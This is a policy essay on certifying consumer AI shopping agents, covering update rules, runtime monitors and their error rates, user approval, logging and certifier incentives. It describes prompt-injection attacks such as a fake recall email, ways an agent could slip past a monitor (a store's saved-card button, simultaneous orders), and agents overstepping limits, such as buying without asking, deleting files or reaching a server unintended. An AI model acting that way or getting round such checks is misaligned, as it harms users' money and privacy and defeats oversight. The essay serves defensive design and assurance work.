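FDA handles later changes through a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the product. According to its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), the plan should describe the specific changes the maker intends to make, set out how the maker will develop and test each one, including the results it must achieve, and assess the benefits and risks.

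For example, the maker of a program that looks for tumors in scans might plan to retrain it on scans from new hospitals. The plan could require the new version to find at least 95% of the tumors in a separate set of scans. If it does, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that the maker must follow the plan exactly. If the maker doesn't, the FDA can take legal action, including seizing the product. The FDA also recommends telling users that the product has such a plan and that updates may change how it performs.

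This approach works best when a change is narrow and the right answer is known. A new model can change how the shopping agent handles every errand, and "better models as they become available" gives almost no detail about what will change. A useful plan would list the harms, set a maximum rate for each, and specify how many errands and attacks the new model must be tested on.

UN Regulation 156, which covers vehicle software updates, adds a way to track versions. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the Spanish text of the regulation, requires two approvals. The carmaker needs a certificate for its system of managing updates, valid for up to three years. It also needs approval for the vehicle type, which authorities grant only after testing a vehicle.

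Carmakers can give the approved software in a vehicle an identification number, which anyone with the right equipment can read through the car's diagnostic port. A register lists the software versions for each number, along with data such as hashes for detecting alterations. When a software change requires a new or extended approval, the number must change too.

Before every update, the carmaker must assess and record whether the update adds or alters functions, and whether the original test results still cover the vehicle. If a change affects the vehicle's technical performance or the required documents, the carmaker notifies the authority. The authority can accept that the vehicle still complies or require a further test report, according to the English wording reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*. Drivers must be able to learn the purpose of an update before it runs.

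A certifier of agents could copy most of this, but two weaknesses would carry over. The carmaker first judges whether an update matters, so the authority may never learn of a mistake in that judgment. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, describes the regulation as audit-based, so much depends on the quality of the company's process. A cloud agent also has no diagnostic port. The provider could display an identification number in the app, but users would have to trust that it matched the software on the server.

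### Which changes could pass automatically

These precedents suggest asking whether a change gives the agent new abilities and whether the old test results still apply to it. For the shopping agent, the rules might look like this:

| Change | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|
| New screen layout, or a lower spending limit | It continues, with an updated manifest |
| Harness repair that doesn't affect what the model reads or which tool calls go through | It continues if the provider's automated tests pass |
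| New version of a listed skill | It covers the new version after a scan and a retest of errands that use the skill |
| New model, system instructions or reasoning setting | It covers the new version only after a regression test and new attacks |
| New tool, new kind of account or higher spending limit | It doesn't cover the new version without a fresh assessment |
| Unannounced change of model, a mismatch with the manifest, or release after a failed test | The certifier suspends it |

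Removing a tool reduces what the agent can do, but the change doesn't belong in the first row. When its usual tool is missing, a model may try another way to finish the errand, as Anthropic's agents did when practice websites failed to load. A provider should be free to remove a tool immediately and test the result afterwards.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for agents inside institutions. When the model's developer releases a new version, the institution must suspend the agent itself, discard the record of its normal behavior, and build a new record before letting the agent return. The rule allows no exceptions for agents in the two highest risk tiers. This makes sense for a bank whose staff can do the agent's work in the meantime, but a household that depends on an agent to reorder allergy tablets could be worse off without it. The provider could keep the certified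 version running while the new one is tested, but a small company that rents its model can do this only while the developer keeps the old model available.

None of these rules covers a redesigned store or a misleading saved note, because neither produces an update to test. Levy and Berger recommend scheduled checks as well as checks after known changes. Testers could run the same set of errands on the live product every week to find out whether the agent can no longer use a store's checkout. They would need to use their own accounts and have the stores' permission.

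### When waiting is more dangerous

Requiring tests before every change can also harm users. Suppose researchers discover an email that makes the agent leak private messages 0.1% of the time, and criminals send it to a million users every week. That would cause about 1,000 leaks a week until the provider released a fix. If recertification took as long as a first AIUC-1 certificate, 4 to 10 weeks, the delay would cause 4,000 to 10,000 leaks. A provider that released the fix immediately to protect its users would lose its certificate, while a competitor that left the flaw in place would keep its certificate.

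This is a strong argument against requiring approval before every change, but it doesn't justify exempting whatever a provider calls a security fix. A new model might resist hostile text better but hostile images worse, as the results for GPT models suggest. Providers would also be tempted to include ordinary improvements in an urgent release.

An emergency rule could depend on what the fix does. A provider could immediately block a website, switch off a tool or add a check before payment, then update the manifest the same day and complete a regression test within a week. If the test failed, the provider would have to restore the previous version or leave the affected feature off. The rule would not cover replacing the model. If only a new model could stop the leak, the provider could disconnect the mailbox while it tested the model, and users would have to find their own receipts for a few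 days.

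## Checking and stopping actions while the agent runs

Runtime monitoring, unlike testing, checks the agent's actions during a real errand, in the user's real accounts. For the shopping agent, the monitor would be a separate program that receives each important tool call before the harness carries it out and can block it.

### A $180 order from an email

A user asks the agent to deal with the week's household email. One message, apparently from the maker of the user's water filter, warns that the filter's housing is faulty and links to a shop selling a replacement for $180. The message may be genuine. The agent has spent $15 this month.

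1. The model calls the payment tool and fills in the shop, the item and the amount.
2. The harness sends this call to the monitor instead of paying.
3. The monitor records the call, the time and the errand.
4. The monitor adds $180 to $15 and gets $195, which is within the $200 limit. It then applies any other rules, such as one requiring the user's approval for orders over $50 from an unfamiliar shop.
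5. The monitor allows the call, blocks it, or holds it while the user decides.

If the monitor checked only the spending limit, it would allow the order even if the email was fraudulent. It would also block the order if the agent had already spent $40, even if the housing was about to flood the kitchen.

The monitor should be separate from the agent. Oswal and Cadeddu consider checks inside the agent's own process the weakest kind, because one fault or careless release can break both the agent and the check. They also point out that an agent may keep retrying after a refusal, whereas a person would read the error and stop. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, therefore goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

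### Which rules a monitor can enforce

A monitor that watches the steps of one run and halts it if the next step would break a rule cannot enforce every rule. It has information only about what has happened so far, not about what will happen later or what would have happened in a different run. Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if each run can be judged without reference to other runs, and every violation happens at a definite step that no later steps can undo. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, which is much narrower than "safety" in the everyday sense.

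A monitor can enforce the rule "Never spend over $200 in a month" because it can keep a running total and identify the payment that would take the total past $200.

"Act in the user's interest" doesn't qualify, because whether an action serves the user can depend on facts that aren't among the agent's steps. When the agent tries to pay $180 for the housing, the order could be a sensible repair or a waste of money, depending on facts such as who wrote the email.

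Checks during a run also can't enforce some rules that sound more precise. If an agent must get a refund for anything that arrives broken, it never breaks the rule at a definite step, because it could still ask tomorrow. A rule against favoring shops that pay commission fails because the bias appears only when somebody compares many errands.

Adding a deadline, such as requiring a refund request within 14days, makes it clear when the agent has broken the rule but doesn't make the rule enforceable. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. The monitor could notice on day 15 that the agent had missed the deadline, but halting the agent wouldn't produce a refund. Similarly, the monitor can stop the agent from signing up for a free trial, but it can't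 stop the shop from charging the card a month later.

A developer can sometimes replace an unenforceable rule with a stricter one that a monitor can enforce. In Schneider's simplest example, a program may not send any message after it has read a file. A similar rule would stop the shopping agent from leaking the mailbox, but it would also stop the agent from ordering the filter whose name it had just found there. Designs like CaMeL use less drastic restrictions on data flow.

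Despite Schneider's result, a developer can still use a second model to guess whether a purchase is in the user's interest. But the guess will sometimes be wrong, so a certificate would have to state how often.

### Five kinds of check

| Check | How it works | What happens to the $180 order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Code compares the call with a number or a list | It passes the spending limit, but a list of approved shops would stop it | Somebody has to foresee the harm |
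| Model-based classifier | A second model compares the call with the user's request | It could go either way, because the request was vague | It makes mistakes |
| Sandbox | The agent can reach only certain files and websites | The agent can't open the linked shop | Each new ability needs setting up |
| Signed payment permission | The payment network compares the charge with what the user authorized | It fails unless it fits the permission | It covers only payments |
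| User confirmation | The user reads the request and decides | It depends on how carefully the user reads | People stop reading |

Developers usually combine several of these methods. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, and a separate reviewer agent decides whether to allow actions outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer judged the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

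A sandbox suits a coding agent better than a shopping agent. A coding agent can do most of its work in one folder, but a shopping agent needs access to shops. A user who wants to try a new shop has to extend the sandbox first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance for this reason.

One advantage of payment permissions is that another company enforces them. In ChatGPT Wallet, the payment network issues a token after the user approves a purchase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). The token has its own card number, security code and expiry date, and neither the shop nor the agent gets the real card details. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, which covers purchases where shops use their own payment companies, limits each token to one use, a maximum amount and a period of validity. If the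 user authorized $180 and a dishonest shop tried to charge $250, the payment should fail even if the agent's harness had a bug.

Permissions can also cover purchases the user hasn't seen yet. Visa's arrangement with OpenAI ties a card credential to one agent and lets the user set spending caps, approval thresholds and permitted merchants, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. He argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that banks and shops should be able to verify cryptographically that a real person authorized an agent, what limits apply, and that the person can revoke the authority at any time. Google and Mastercard have each proposed a similar scheme.

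None of these schemes can verify that the housing is faulty. If the user has authorized up to $200 a month at any shop, a fraudulent $180 order is a valid payment. Fraud systems may also reject legitimate purchases by agents, according to an OpenAI warning reported by Constantin, and some companies, including Amazon, block all purchases by agents.

### Missed harms, false alarms and delay

The best measurements of model-based classifiers come from coding agents. "Overeager" actions in the table go beyond what the user asked for, such as deleting files to free up space.

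| Classifier and test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, 52 overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code, 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, dangerous commands in 1,053 sessions | 11% |
| Claude Code, attacks by the safety company Apollo Research | 12%, then 7% after changes |
| Codex, synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Codex, synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, 128 deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% |

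The first two rows are early figures from Anthropic, which BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* repeats. The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. The next two rows come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the two Codex rows come from Trębacz and colleagues.

The 81% figure comes from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The testers chose cases where it was unclear what the user had permitted, and many of the risky changes were file edits that never went through the classifier. The result is therefore a poor estimate of everyday performance. But a request like "deal with the household email" is similarly ambiguous, so a household agent may meet such cases more often than the other tests suggest.

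The 0.7% miss rate for Codex covers only attacks that run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that delete or alter data, the reviewer missed 9.8%, mostly, they say, because the actions weren't serious enough to deny. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without the reviewer and 5.83% with it, so the reviewer seems to have prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, the test used a browser connection that OpenAI hadn't built, and OpenAI has since updated the reviewer. Even so, the gap between 70% and the 99.3% implied by the 0.7% miss rate is a good reason for a certifier to run its own test.

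In the same evaluation, none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models with the classifier on. But only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so the result is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of the classifier's effect.

False alarms are less common. Anthropic's early figure was 0.4% of 10,000 real requests. Codex's reviewer denied 0.9% of requests in a sample of real use, and some of those denials were presumably right. At a rate of 0.4%, a household agent that made 50 checked calls a day would be wrongly blocked once every five days on average. Most people could tolerate that if the agent told them what it hadn't done.

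How long a check delays the agent depends on the kind of check. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) cites a Microsoft toolkit that enforces rules on agents in less than a millisecond. A classifier runs another model, so Anthropic uses a fast first stage, which flags about 8.5% of harmless traffic according to Claude Almanac, and a second stage that clears most of the harmless traffic flagged by the first. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns of a possible "small impact" on cost and delay but gives no figure. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for the extra computing. Asking the user is far slower. Fifty approvals a day at 15 seconds each would leave the agent idle for more than 12 minutes.

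### Whether people read what they approve

Anthropic's figures suggest that user confirmation often works badly as a safety check, even though it leaves the decision to the person with the most to lose. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, but this doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

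The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6% instead of 89.0%. For routine requests like these, adding human review to the classifier made almost no difference.

Anthropic published the experiment to justify making the classifier the default. The testers were working on somebody else's project, so they had less reason to be careful than people spending their own money. People also don't approve everything. When Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. A request to buy a $180 filter housing from an unfamiliar shop may get as much attention as a plan, because it is rare, is easy to understand and includes a price. This is a guess, since nobody in these studies was buying anything.

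If it is right, an agent should rarely ask for approval, and mainly about things the user can judge. The request should include the reason for the purchase. "Buy filter housing, $180?" is easy to approve without thinking, while "An email from an address you've never dealt with recommends this" gives the user something to check. A fingerprint scan confirms that the phone's owner approved the purchase, but the owner may not have read the request.

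It also matters whether the agent can act without asking the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an earlier agent that OpenAI trained to ask before important actions. In tests, it asked before 91% of relevant actions, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and before 100% of financial transactions. These results are reassuring, but asking still depended on the model's behavior, as it did when Operator bought the $31 eggs. In ChatGPT Wallet, no payment token exists until the user approves, so a model that doesn't ask can't pay through the wallet.

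Companies expect their agents to ask users for approval less often. Visa thinks people will approve most agent purchases at first, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI plans to let users set limits in advance. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated checks would replace approval of each action by default in most Claude apps. On the evidence above, this may well reduce harm, but a certificate would then depend more on the monitor's error rates and less on the user.

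### Noticing harm afterward

When a monitor misses a harmful action, someone can still notice it later, but how much this helps depends on the harm. A user who learns of the filter order within an hour can probably cancel it, but nobody can take back a bank statement from a stranger who has read it. A short delay before an action takes effect can give the user time to prevent the harm. If the agent held every email to a new recipient for ten minutes and notified the user, the user could stop some mistaken emails before they were sent.

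Loosemore (2026) argues in *Know Your Agent* that the businesses agents deal with should help customers check and reverse what their agents do. A shop could require fresh confirmation from the customer before accepting an unusual order, send a receipt directly to the customer, and offer a way to undo the order. These measures work even if the shop can't tell that it is dealing with an agent, which matters because many agents use the customer's own browser and login.

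The provider needs a log of the tool calls to find out what went wrong. When users told Anthropic that its research agent was missing information that was easy to find, the team couldn't tell whether the cause was bad searches, poor choice of sources or broken tools. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, report that the team found the causes only after it began recording each step the agent took in real use.

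In a dispute, the user also needs a reason to trust the log, because the provider wrote it. In Oswal and Cadeddu's signed log, each entry depends on a hash of earlier entries, so if someone alters an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. They admit that an operator who controlled both the database and the signing keys could rewrite the whole log, though a customer who had exported an earlier copy could expose the rewrite. An export can also be incomplete even if every entry in it is genuine, so it should state the period it covers and whether anything is missing.

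A log is useful only if someone looks at it. The false police tip, for example, went undiscovered for 72 days. A certificate could require the provider to review a sample of errands, accept reports from users and report serious incidents to the certifier within a set time. A useful incident report would give the version, the kind of errand, the number of people affected and the time from the first harm to its discovery, and it wouldn't need to include anyone's mail.

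The provider then has to stop the harm. Oswal and Cadeddu's monitor checks a stop switch before every action, so an agent in the middle of an errand stops at its next step. If a service handles 50 million errands a day, a hostile web page that affects one in 1,000 would cause about 35 harmful errands a minute. Suspending the agents after ten minutes would limit the total to about 350, while waiting six hours would allow about 12,500. The provider might need to suspend only one tool or block one website, so that people can still use the agent for other errands, such as reordering their medicine.

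### Monitoring in a household

Companies that use agents often have staff who read alerts and know which ones matter. In a household, the alerts go to the person who wanted to save time by installing the agent. A message that the agent "attempted an out-of-policy network request" will mean nothing to most people. The provider therefore has to handle most alerts itself and send users only questions they can answer, such as whether they know a particular shop.

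The provider can check and stop actions only by seeing some of what the agent does. A fixed spending rule needs just the amount and the date. A classifier that judges whether the $180 order fits the user's request has to read the request and probably the email. Better detection tends to require seeing more. Anthropic improved Claude Code's classifier against Apollo's attacks mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the encrypted messaging app Signal, has warned about how much personal data agents need. "There's no model to do that encrypted," she said, according to PC Gamer.

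Logs create a second copy of the same private material. Someone who broke into the provider's log store might find medical appointments, home addresses and bank letters from a million mailboxes. Oswal and Cadeddu's system reduces this risk for actions it doesn't recognize by recording field names but not their contents. A household log could similarly record that the agent sent a "message" and an "attachment" to a certain website. But an investigator couldn't then tell whether the attachment was a receipt or a tax return. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the contents on the user's own device, or encrypt them with a key only the user has, and let the user decide whether to share them after an incident.

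When OpenClaw runs on a home computer, there may be no company to receive the alerts, review the logs or suspend the agent when researchers find a flaw. The user can also edit the monitor's rules, and so can the agent if it has full access to the computer.

Outside services can fill part of this gap. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a wallet that works with OpenClaw. The agent requests a card number for one purchase, and the user approves the request on a website or in a separate phone app. The real card details never reach the home computer, so a compromised agent can't read them from a file. The wallet protects only the payment, so for the mailbox the user would depend on whatever limits the mail company offers.

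### What a certifier can check in advance

Schneider's result assumes that the monitor receives every relevant step, that the agent can't tamper with the monitor, and that the monitor can stop the agent. A certifier can check all three before anyone installs the product.

The first check is often the hardest, because the agent may have several ways to take the same action. The shopping agent's payment tool may go through the monitor, but many people have a card saved in their account at a large store. If the agent can click "Buy now" there, the monitor may register only a click in the browser, and the $200 limit won't apply. The certifier should list every way the agent can spend money or send information, then try each one. If it can't block purchases with saved cards, the certificate should exclude stores where the user has saved one.

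The certifier can read the code and permissions to confirm that the agent can't tamper with the rules, the running total or the log. Meta's Sentinel, which Muse can't override, is at least designed to meet this requirement.

Other faults appear only when the monitor is running. A tester could submit two $150 orders simultaneously, since a badly designed monitor might compare each with a total of zero and approve both. The tester could also switch the monitor off during an errand. The agent should then stop spending, although Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge the drawback that any monitor failure leads to refusals for everyone. And the tester could press the stop button during a long errand, count the actions that still go through, and compare them with the log.

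For a model-based classifier, the certifier needs error rates measured on harmful and harmless calls that the developer has never seen. If the classifier blocks all 300 independent harmful calls in a test, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on its miss rate for harms of that kind. Testers can write the harmful calls themselves, so this takes much less time than waiting for the agent to misbehave.

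The rate at which the agent attempts harm can be multiplied by the monitor's miss rate only if the miss rate was measured on the kinds of harm this agent actually attempts. If the agent attempts a harmful action on one errand in 10,000 and the monitor misses 10% of these actions, multiplying gives one in 100,000, and the busy user's yearly chance of harm would fall from 17% to 1.8%. But the monitor could miss more than 10% if the same things fool it and the agent, such as a convincing fake recall notice. This is especially likely if the same company trained both. The certifier should therefore also test the agent and monitor together on the errands and attacks where the agent fails.

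These results apply only while the monitor is on. In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the permission checks. If the shopping agent has a similar setting, its certificate should lapse for any user who turns that setting on, and the app should warn them that it has lapsed.

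## Who assesses, who pays and who is liable

Buyers can't run 300,000 test errands or read the harness's code, so they have to trust whoever did. How much they should trust a certificate depends partly on what its issuer knows how to check, what the provider lets it see, who pays it, and what it can do if the agent turns out to be unsafe.

### Six possible issuers

| Issuer | Competence | Access | Income | Power to withdraw approval |
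|---|---|---|---|---|
| App store | Reviewing apps | The app, but usually not the provider's servers | Commission on sales | Can remove the app, though a cloud agent keeps running |
| Accounting firm | Checking records and controls | Internal records | Fees from the company it examines | Can give an unfavorable opinion |
| Test laboratory | Designing and running tests | Whatever the maker submits | Fees from the maker | Can withdraw its mark |
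| Insurer | Estimating losses | The customer's application, and later its claims | Premiums | Can raise the price or refuse to renew |
| Consumer group | Testing products as buyers use them | The product on sale | Members and donors | Can publish a bad rating |
| Government | Varies, and may depend on outside experts | Whatever the law lets it demand | Taxes | Can fine the company or ban the product |

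Buying the product like anyone else gives the consumer group an advantage, even though it seems to have the worst access. A provider that knows which account belongs to a laboratory could give that account a better model or closer monitoring. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they ran. A laboratory could avoid this by opening some of its test accounts anonymously.

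Assessors with closer access to an AI system are often less independent. In its guide to assessing AI systems, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), an American nonprofit, rates a company's assessment of itself as low in independence, although the company has the best access. A credible outsider with little interest in the result is more independent but has to ask for access. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns, however, that many assessors are small and could become financially dependent on the AI companies they evaluate. A laboratory that earned 40% of its income from one company, for example, could lose that income if it failed the company's agent.

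### Edelman's test of trust seals

Online shoppers in the 2000s had a similar problem with unfamiliar websites. Private organizations sold "trust" seals to sites that met their rules. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than sites without one.

Edelman measured how sites behaved using data from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised, whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the messages each address received. It also installed sites' programs on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. For about half a million popular sites, Edelman compared the results with the member lists of two seal organizations, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine.

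| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 (2.5%) |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman accounted for traffic and type of site. It also remained among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

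Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. A dubious site may gain much more from a seal than a famous store that shoppers already trust, so dubious sites are especially likely to apply if the rules are easy to meet. In Edelman's data, about 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones, so a well-informed shopper should have become slightly more suspicious on seeing it.

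TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own assessments, while BBBOnLine required membership in a local Better Business Bureau and a satisfactory record of handling complaints. BBBOnLine's members did better, but this may have been chance. An average group of 287 sites would have included about seven untrustworthy ones, and about 7% of such groups would have included three or fewer. The stricter process was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates and later closed the program to new applicants.

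TRUSTe's result was bad partly because its seal didn't restrict software downloads or the amount of email a site could send. One certified site, maxmoolah.com, led to 485 emails a week at a single test address, which didn't necessarily break TRUSTe's rules. Edelman counts such sites as untrustworthy because shoppers seemed to treat the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. That may be true, but it doesn't show how many bad applicants TRUSTe certified. Edelman also reports that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in its first ten years and had not required a change from any member in response to 3,416 complaints since January 2003. TRUSTe's incentives were poor too, since a certifier that earns a fee for each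 certificate and nothing for a rejection is unlikely to set tough rules (Edelman, 2006).

TRUSTe's seal also became less reliable over time. The untrustworthy share of its members rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, although Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behavior. The respectable early members gave the seal a reputation that worse sites could use. A new certificate for agents may similarly look excellent as long as most of its holders are well-known companies.

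The same arithmetic shows how strict a certifier of agents would have to be. Suppose there are 1,000 shopping agents, and 100 of them often leak email. If the makers of 60% of the leaky agents apply for a certificate, but only 20% of the other makers do, the certifier gets 60 leaky agents and 180 sound ones. If it passes them all, 25% of certified agents will be leaky, compared with about 5% of uncertified ones. Even if it rejected no sound agents, it would have to reject more than two-thirds of the leaky applicants before certified agents were less likely to be leaky than uncertified ones. If it rejected 90% of the leaky applicants, about 3% of certified agents would be leaky, compared with nearly 12% of the rest.

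### When the tester also sells insurance

AIUC has more roles than TRUSTe had. It runs AIUC-1, from writing the standard to issuing the certificates, and also sells insurance for agents. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser compares this to the credit rating business, in which an agency earns its fee from the company it is judging. Partly for that reason, many ratings were too generous in the years leading up to the crash of 2008. Zeltser also cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step.

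AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to test accurately, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. This approach has good precedents. Insurers supported the early fire tests at Underwriters Laboratories, whose UL mark is now on many American appliances. They also fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. But carmakers don't pay the institute for their ratings, whereas AIUC's business depends on companies that want a certificate.

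The strength of the founders' argument depends on how much AIUC would lose. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), which draws on media reports, AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. It designs and prices policies for an insurance company that pays the claims, and it earns a commission, which may include a bonus when losses are low. Mindgard sells security testing for AI, so it has an interest in this market.

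Suppose a policy costs $100,000 a year, and AIUC keeps $20,000 plus a $5,000 bonus if losses stay low. A $2 million claim would cost the insurer $2 million but AIUC only the $5,000 bonus. The insurer might also stop working with AIUC, which would cost AIUC much more, but probably only after several bad years.

The insurance also rewards AIUC only for predicting harm that leads to claims. If a certified agent leaked 10,000 people's email and nobody traced the leak, there would be no claim. Consumers' losses are especially likely to go unclaimed, since few people will sue over one leaked message or a $38 filter.

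Several kinds of evidence could show which effect dominates:

- **Incidents.** Someone other than AIUC could repeat Edelman's comparison, with certified agents and similar uncertified ones.
- **Premiums and claims.** Agents that did worse in AIUC's tests should have more claims and pay more for insurance. If premiums hardly varied with the results, AIUC presumably wouldn't have much confidence in its own tests.
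- **Retests.** An outside laboratory could retest a random sample of both certified and rejected agents. Honest mistakes should go in both directions, while a conflict of interest should mostly produce certificates for agents that deserved to fail.
- **Withdrawals.** AIUC could publish how many agents fail a quarterly test and how many then lose their certificates. Mindgard finds no public procedure for what happens after a failed test.

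AIUC is best placed to supply the data on premiums and withdrawals. Until it does, both the criticism and the defense rest mainly on reasoning about incentives.

### Outside audits of AI developers

The White House and Illinois have both moved this year toward outside audits of AI developers, but not of consumer products.

On September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for internal controls on advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. President Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution"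 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalized self-regulation.

The companies have since agreed to some deadlines. By December 31, they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The companies have said only that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

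The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, the first accredited auditor for AIUC-1, and would benefit from stricter rules on who can do assessments. But the gap is real, because a developer could hire the firm that designed its controls and still say it had an external auditor.

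Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is stricter. Developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue will need a yearly independent audit from January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Auditors must have demonstrated expertise in the safety of such models and no financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Developers must also publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report.

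Qualified auditors may be hard to find. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) argues that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. The people who know most about advanced models often work for the developers or depend on them for income, so few may be both expert and independent.

The accord and SB 315 could still help consumers a little. The accord's controls should keep models from getting into other systems in unintended ways, as Mythos Preview did on the university's server. But an auditor could approve OpenAI's controls without checking whether a dot buys the right television. SB 315 doesn't apply to the small company behind the shopping agent, because the company has too little revenue and rents its model.

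Policymakers could extend such audits to consumer agents, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system can protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do. The same group's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessors may have fewer conflicts of interest, but that they too face the problem of AI tests often not measuring what their designers intended.

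Britain has treated outside assessment partly as an industry to develop. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published under the previous government, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market. It valued the market at about £1 billion in 2024 and said this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI fell. Independent assessors made up a fairly small part of the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls the field fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examines the case for turning it into a profession. Common qualifications would help make assessors more competent, but they wouldn't change who pays them.

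### When a certified product harms someone

Certifiers often try to avoid responsibility for their certificates. Edelman found that TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, even though sites displayed the seal to encourage users to trust them. He suggests holding certifiers liable if they fall short of a reasonable standard of care.

Courts have sometimes let injured consumers sue the organization that endorsed a product. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped on her kitchen floor in new shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal. A California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation because it had endorsed the shoes for its own financial benefit and encouraged people to rely on its seal. The court didn't let her hold the publisher strictly liable, as a manufacturer could be.

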